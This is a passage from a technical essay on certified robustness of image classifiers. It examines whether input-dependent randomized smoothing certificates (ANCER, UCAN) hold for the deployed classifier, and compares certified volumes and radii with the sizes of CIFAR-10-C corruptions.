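If ANCER processed the clean picture first, the altered cat would fall inside a region stored in its memory under a different class, and the system would abstain.

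The gap remains without the offset, because the noise's shape can also encode h's answer. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 12 in the top half of the picture and 10 in the bottom half when h returns "cat", and the reverse when it returns "dog". With about 1,500 values in each half, f can detect almost without error which half is noisier. The frozen radius is then 10 × 3.8 = 38, but a perturbation that changes h's answer still changes the deployed classifier's answer. ANCER is less likely to produce such an encoding, since it searches for the noise after training the network. Without a memory, though, its certificates for the deployed classifier have the same logical gap.

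### How close UCAN comes to this

There is no evidence that UCAN's trained networks replace images with stock pictures. Hong and colleagues report that the generator produces large offsets to compensate for strong noise, and that the objects remain recognizable in the noisy images. But training can push the generator toward the counterexample, because the loss rewards correct answers on noisy copies of training images, and an offset that makes the class of x easier to recognize can help produce them. No term in the loss penalizes an offset that changes sharply between x and x + δ.

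The generator networks also receive the image without added noise, so they may be as vulnerable to invisible changes as any unprotected network. Certified accuracy does not measure this vulnerability, because the certification procedure never runs the generator on an altered image. One test would be to attack the whole system, including the generator, with perturbations smaller than the certified radius. If even one of them changed the prediction, and sampling error could not explain the change, then the radius does not hold for the deployed classifier.

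A bound on the generator's sensitivity could make part of the method sound. Suppose σ is the same for every input and only the offset varies. The deployed classifier's noisy copies of x + δ are then exactly those that the frozen classifier would produce for the perturbation

δ + μ(x + δ) − μ(x).

If the offset changes by at most L per unit of distance, this perturbation is at most 1 + L times as long as δ. A frozen certified radius of 2.25 then guarantees the deployed answer for δ of length up to 2.25/(1 + L), or 1.125 for L = 1. In the stock-image example, a tiny change to the input moves the offset by 55, so no useful L exists. If σ also varies with the input, the certificate needs a further correction, and the limits from *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* allow little such variation in high dimensions.

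## What does certified volume measure?

If the noise distribution is the same for every input, the certificate holds for the deployed classifier throughout the ellipsoid. But the ellipsoid's volume counts every point equally, including changes that no attacker or camera would produce. A larger volume therefore means more protection only if the added region includes changes that could occur in practice.

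The calculations that follow rest on the geometry of balls and ellipsoids. The papers supply only the measured radii, volumes and corruption sizes.

### Volumes in 3,072 dimensions

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube. Each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, so the cube has a volume of 1. A ball of radius 1 in the same space has a volume of about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁶. A ball would need a radius of 13.4 to match the cube's volume, but a ball centered on a mid-gray image extends outside the cube once its radius exceeds 0.5.

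In this many dimensions, a modest change in length produces an enormous change in volume. On the networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method, ANCER raised the average proxy radius from 1.117 with per-input isotropic noise to 1.772, a factor of 1.586. If one image's proxy radius grows by that factor, the volume of its region grows by a factor of about 10⁶¹⁶. Similarly, projected smoothing's lead of 706 orders of magnitude over ANCER is a factor of about 1.7 per dimension.

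The proxy radius is easier to read than volume, but it ranks regions in the same order, and that ranking can mislead when the regions have different shapes. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* lists median certified volumes on CIFAR-10 for balls in three norms. The next table converts these volumes into radii and into changes measured in the 255 brightness steps.

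| Region | Volume | Radius in its own norm | Proxy radius | Largest change to a single value | Largest equal change to all values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball | 10⁻⁹⁵⁷³ | 0.43 | 0.01 | 110 steps | 0.04 steps |
| ℓ2 ball | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ | 0.51 | 0.51 | 129 steps | 2.3 steps |
| ℓ∞ ball | 10⁻⁶¹⁰² | 0.005 | 0.14 | 1.3 steps | 1.3 steps |

The ℓ∞ ball's volume is 3,471 orders of magnitude larger than the ℓ1 ball's, but the ℓ1 ball allows a change 84 times as large when an attacker alters a single value. The volume ranking agrees with the last column because nearly every point in these regions changes most of the values slightly. Points that change one value a lot make up almost none of the volume, even if those are the changes the defender worries about.

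### Semi-axes longer than the pixel range

A pixel value between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1, but a semi-axis of the certified ellipsoid can be longer than 1. The tip of such a semi-axis is an image with a pixel value outside this range, but the certified volume still includes it.

This matters less than one might expect for regions like ANCER's, because hardly any of their volume is near the tips. At a random point in the ellipsoid, a pixel value typically differs from the original by the semi-axis length divided by √3072 (about 55). For a semi-axis of 1.77, the typical change is 0.03, or 8 brightness steps.

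Pixel values that are pure black or white have a larger effect, since half of all changes to them fall outside the valid range. If an image has 500 such values, only about one part in 10¹⁵⁰ of the ellipsoid consists of valid images. The same fraction of a ball around that image is valid, so the comparison between the two regions hardly changes.

Extremely long semi-axes distort the comparison. If a ball of radius 1 around a mid-gray image is stretched along one pixel value until that semi-axis is 1,000, its volume grows by a factor of 1,000, but the part that consists of valid images grows by a factor of only 22. Stretching the semi-axis to a million multiplies the volume by another 1,000 and adds practically nothing to the valid part. Both certificates are correct if the classifier ignores that pixel, but almost all of the added volume is useless because it contains no valid images.

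*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* avoids this problem by counting only valid images, and it calls volume the natural scalar measure for anisotropic regions. But this count still includes many images that nobody will ever submit to the classifier.

### An ellipsoid with one short semi-axis

An ellipsoid in 3,072 dimensions with one semi-axis of 0.01 and 3,071 semi-axes of 1.01 has a certified radius of 0.01. Its proxy radius is 1.008, and its volume is about 190 billion times that of a ball of radius 1.

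An attacker would use the short direction. Random noise has no preferred direction, so one might expect the volume to be a better guide there. To find out how much random noise the ellipsoid covers, write aᵢ for its semi-axes and let δ be a perturbation of length ℓ in a random direction. The ellipsoid covers δ if

δ₁²/a₁² + … + δₙ²/aₙ² ≤ 1.

In a random direction, each δᵢ² averages ℓ²/n. The left side therefore averages ℓ² times the mean of 1/aᵢ², and this equals 1 when

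ℓ = 1 / √(mean of 1/aᵢ²).

This length is 1 divided by the root mean square of the inverse semi-axes. The short semi-axis contributes 10,000/3,072, or 3.26, to the mean square, and all the others together contribute 0.98. The mean square is therefore 4.24 and the length is 0.49, less than half the proxy radius.

Coverage falls gradually with length here because a single term dominates the sum. The ellipsoid covers 68% of random directions at length 0.49, half at 0.64, and 6% at 1. The unit ball has a tiny fraction of the ellipsoid's volume, but it covers all directions up to length 1.

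### Which perturbations an ellipsoid covers

The same argument works for any noise-like perturbation. Suppose δ varies randomly around zero with covariance matrix C, which records how strongly the perturbation affects each direction. The average of δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is then the trace of Σ⁻¹C, the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. The ellipsoid typically covers the perturbation if

tr(Σ⁻¹C) < r².

For Gaussian perturbations, this limit is sharp when many directions contribute about equally, because their fluctuations cancel out. If a few directions dominate, as in the last example, coverage falls off gradually. Markov's inequality gives a weaker guarantee for every distribution with this covariance. The ellipsoid covers at least 90% of the perturbations if the trace is at most r²/10.

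The condition depends on how Σ and C are aligned, which the ellipsoid's volume does not reflect. Suppose half of the 3,072 semi-axes are 0.5 and the other half are 2. The proxy radius is then 1, the same as for the unit ball. The next table gives the greatest length at which each of four kinds of noise typically stays inside each region.

| Where the noise falls | Ellipsoid | Unit ball |
|---|---|---|
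| Only along the short semi-axes | 0.50 | 1 |
| Evenly in all directions | 0.69 | 1 |
| In proportion to the ellipsoid's own shape | 1.46 | 1 |
| Only along the long semi-axes | 2.00 | 1 |

The ellipsoid is half as good as the ball in the first row and twice as good in the last.

The second row illustrates a general rule. For noise spread evenly over all directions, the limit always lies between the certified radius and the proxy radius, because a harmonic mean never exceeds a geometric mean. The proxy radius therefore overstates how much evenly spread noise the region covers, unless the region is a ball. Even someone who cares more about average noise than about attackers thus has good reason to agree with Hong and colleagues that volume is only an auxiliary measure.

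If Σ is diagonal, the trace depends only on the size of the perturbation in each pixel value, not on correlations between pixel values. A diagonal ellipsoid therefore has the same limit for brightening the whole image evenly as for sensor noise that is equally strong everywhere. A full covariance matrix can allow different limits for the two. Suppose all semi-axes are 1, and we lengthen the one that points toward brighter and darker images to 5. The ellipsoid now covers even brightness changes up to length 5, which is a large improvement if lighting is the main thing that varies where the system operates, but its proxy radius rises by only 0.05%.

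The cylinders certified by projected smoothing limit only the part of a perturbation that lies in the retained directions. When 450 of 3,072 directions are retained, noise spread evenly over all directions has about 38% of its length in the retained ones. A cylinder of radius 0.5 therefore covers such noise up to a length of about 1.3. The benefit is much smaller for a brightness change, which lies mostly in the retained directions because overall brightness is one of the main ways photographs differ.

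### How large common corruptions are

CIFAR-10-C is a standard set of corrupted copies of the CIFAR-10 test images. It covers 15 kinds of artificial corruption, including blur, weather effects, sensor noise and compression, each at five levels of severity. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, measured the average ℓ2 distance between the clean and corrupted images. The next table gives their results for seven of the 15 kinds.

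| Corruption | Mildest level | Middle level | Severest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 1.61 | 2.98 |
| JPEG compression | 1.59 | 2.07 | 2.38 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.19 | 4.31 | 5.34 |
| Brightness | 2.26 | 6.85 | 12.95 |
| Motion blur | 2.40 | 4.33 | 4.97 |
| Fog | 2.81 | 7.18 | 10.20 |
| Elastic distortion | 7.37 | 6.11 | 4.76 |

The median average length across all 75 combinations of corruption kind and severity is 4.64. Certified regions are much smaller. On the Cohen networks, the average certified radius with fixed noise was 0.722, and only one combination has an average length below that. Two are below the 1.117 of per-input isotropic noise, three are below ANCER's average certified radius of 1.449, and seven are below ANCER's average proxy radius of 1.772. Those seven are the three mildest levels of defocus blur, the two mildest levels of pixelation, and the mildest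 levels of JPEG compression and shot noise (the graininess of photographs taken in low light).

If every corruption spread its change evenly over the pixel values, the proxy radius would be an upper limit on what a diagonal ellipsoid covers. ANCER's 10⁶¹⁶-fold gain in volume would then cover at most five more of the 75 combinations, by this rough comparison of averages. That count is generous because the averages pool several networks. For ANCER's best single network, the average of 1.025 exceeds the length of only one combination, and the average of 1.163 exceeds the lengths of only two.

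Some images have unusually large certified regions, which averages don't show. ANCER certified 17% of the test images at radius 2.0 and 10% at radius 2.5, so its inscribed balls alone cover the mildest Gaussian noise for between 10% and 17% of the images.

The mismatch grows with image size. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 per value, about the mildest level in CIFAR-10-C, has a length of 2.2 on a CIFAR-10 image and 15.5 on an ImageNet image. ANCER's average proxy radius on ImageNet was 1.981, only slightly larger than on CIFAR-10.

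### Do the long semi-axes point toward real corruptions?

Real corruptions do not change every pixel equally, so an ellipsoid may do better or worse than these comparisons suggest. Blur mostly changes the edges in an image. ANCER usually puts the strongest noise on the background, so its certified region may allow only small changes to the object's outline. Snow also falls on the background, which should help the ellipsoid. The volume does not show which of these effects is larger.

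It would be easy to test what share of real corruptions fall inside the certified regions. CIFAR-10-C provides the clean original of every corrupted image, so one could compute δᵀΣ⁻¹δ for each pair and compare it with r². The main results for ANCER, RANCER, RDDRS and UCAN don't include this share. They give accuracy at a stated radius or proxy radius.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* comes closest to showing whether certified ellipsoids contain naturally occurring changes to an image, because it shapes the noise according to how similar images differ and targets meaningful changes to a photograph. But its certified accuracy doesn't measure how many naturally occurring changes fall inside the ellipsoids.

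*GSmooth* (2022) avoids the problem by certifying the parameters of a transformation, such as the strength of a zoom blur, instead of the resulting pixel changes. A blur that changes the pixel values a lot may correspond to a small change in one parameter. The paper's classifiers were also more accurate than earlier methods on most types of corruption in a subset of CIFAR-10-C. These accuracies are empirical, and the certificate covers only transformations that someone has modeled in advance.

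When the noise is fitted to each input, even a favorable count would not be enough, because a photograph taken in fog has no clear version that the system could have certified first. A guarantee around an imagined clear photograph would not apply to the foggy one.

### ANCER's invisible changes

Eiras and colleagues illustrate this more directly with altered images that lie outside the best ball but inside ANCER's ellipsoid. The images show that a ball can leave out changes that a person would call negligible. This is not surprising, because any ellipsoid that extends beyond a ball contains points outside it, and in 3,072 dimensions a perturbation can be fairly long without being visible. For example, a perturbation of length 1.5, spread evenly, changes each value by only about 7 brightness steps.

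The pictures do not show that a camera or an attacker would produce these particular changes, or that a classifier smoothed with isotropic noise misclassifies the altered images. That classifier may well classify images correctly outside its certified ball. To show a practical benefit, one would need to take perturbations from a source other than the ellipsoid and count how many fall inside it.

Projected smoothing has evidence of this kind for attacks restricted to low-variance directions. That experiment does not cover fog or blur, which a defender would have to check separately.

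### Resisting noise outside the certified region

The short certified radii do not mean that smoothed classifiers fail on ordinary sensor noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that the smoothing noise is much larger than the perturbations they certify and can be thought of as drowning them out. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 27.7, more than twice the largest average norm of any corruption type in CIFAR-10-C.

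For random noise, one can turn this intuition into a guarantee. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the certified ball has a radius of 1.16. Gaussian sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 per value has a length close to 2.2, so practically every noisy image lies outside the ball.

The sensor noise and the smoothing noise add up to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.04²) = 0.5016. The worst base classifier for this change returns the right class only when the total noise vector is short. Even for that classifier, the right class has an average probability of about 98%, which leaves about 2% for the wrong classes combined. The right class can lose its majority only on noisy images where the wrong classes have a combined probability of at least one half, which is true of at most about 4% of them. So g returns the same class for at least 96% of the noisy images.

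This argument works without an ellipsoid or per-input noise. It applies only to random noise of a known kind, while the ball also covers perturbations in any direction an attacker chooses. For sensor noise, though, the calculation answers the question directly, which a larger certified volume would not do with certainty.

### Does a larger protected region help in practice?

Kireev and colleagues provide indirect evidence from adversarial training. An ordinary network classified 74.6% of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly. Training against ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.1 raised this to 83.4%, even though nearly all the corruptions are more than ten times that length.

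Training against larger perturbations did not help further. Kireev and colleagues tried ℓ2 lengths from 0.01 to 1.0, and 0.1 gave the best average accuracy on corrupted images. The drawback was clearer with ℓ∞ perturbations, where a limit of one brightness step gave 82.7% and the usual limit of eight steps gave 73.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training. They explain that stronger training lowers accuracy on clean images, and accuracy on corrupted ones falls with it.

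These networks were not smoothed and had no certified ellipsoids, so their results do not apply directly here. But the results show that protection against worst-case changes can extend far beyond the region used in training, and that enlarging that region can make a network worse on the corruptions people encounter in practice.

The best length also varied with the corruption. It was 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, which turns scattered pixel values black or white. On fog and low contrast, the adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one.

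The ℓ2 length of an image change is a poor guide to how much it lowers accuracy. Fog and brightness changes have similar ℓ2 lengths, but fog lowers accuracy much more. The length of elastic distortion falls from 7.37 to 4.76 as its severity rises. Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal activations of a trained network, tracked error rates better than ℓ2 distance did for every type of corruption except noise. So a region's volume, which adds up all the pixel changes in it, is unlikely to measure how much damage the region prevents.

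### The reply from the superset test

Supporters of volume can answer that the superset test of Eiras and colleagues also protects the worst case. An ellipsoid with a semi-axis of 0.01 would fail the test against any ball with a radius above 0.01, however large the ellipsoid's volume. An ellipsoid that passes certifies every perturbation the ball did, provided its guarantee applies to the deployed classifier.

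Showing that the ellipsoid contains the ball is a good answer to the objection that volume hides weak directions, but it doesn't settle how large the benefit is. For example, the unit ball in 3,072 dimensions can be enlarged by doubling half of its semi-axes from 1 to 2, or by stretching a single semi-axis to about 10⁴⁶² and leaving the rest at 1. Both ellipsoids contain the ball and have a proxy radius of 1.41.

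The first ellipsoid typically covers evenly spread noise up to a length of 1.26, compared with 1 for the ball. The second improves on the ball by less than 0.02%, and virtually all of its added volume consists of impossible images. Yet both ellipsoids have the same volume and get the same result on the superset test. A test on CIFAR-10-C could distinguish them by counting the corruptions that each ellipsoid covers and the ball does not.
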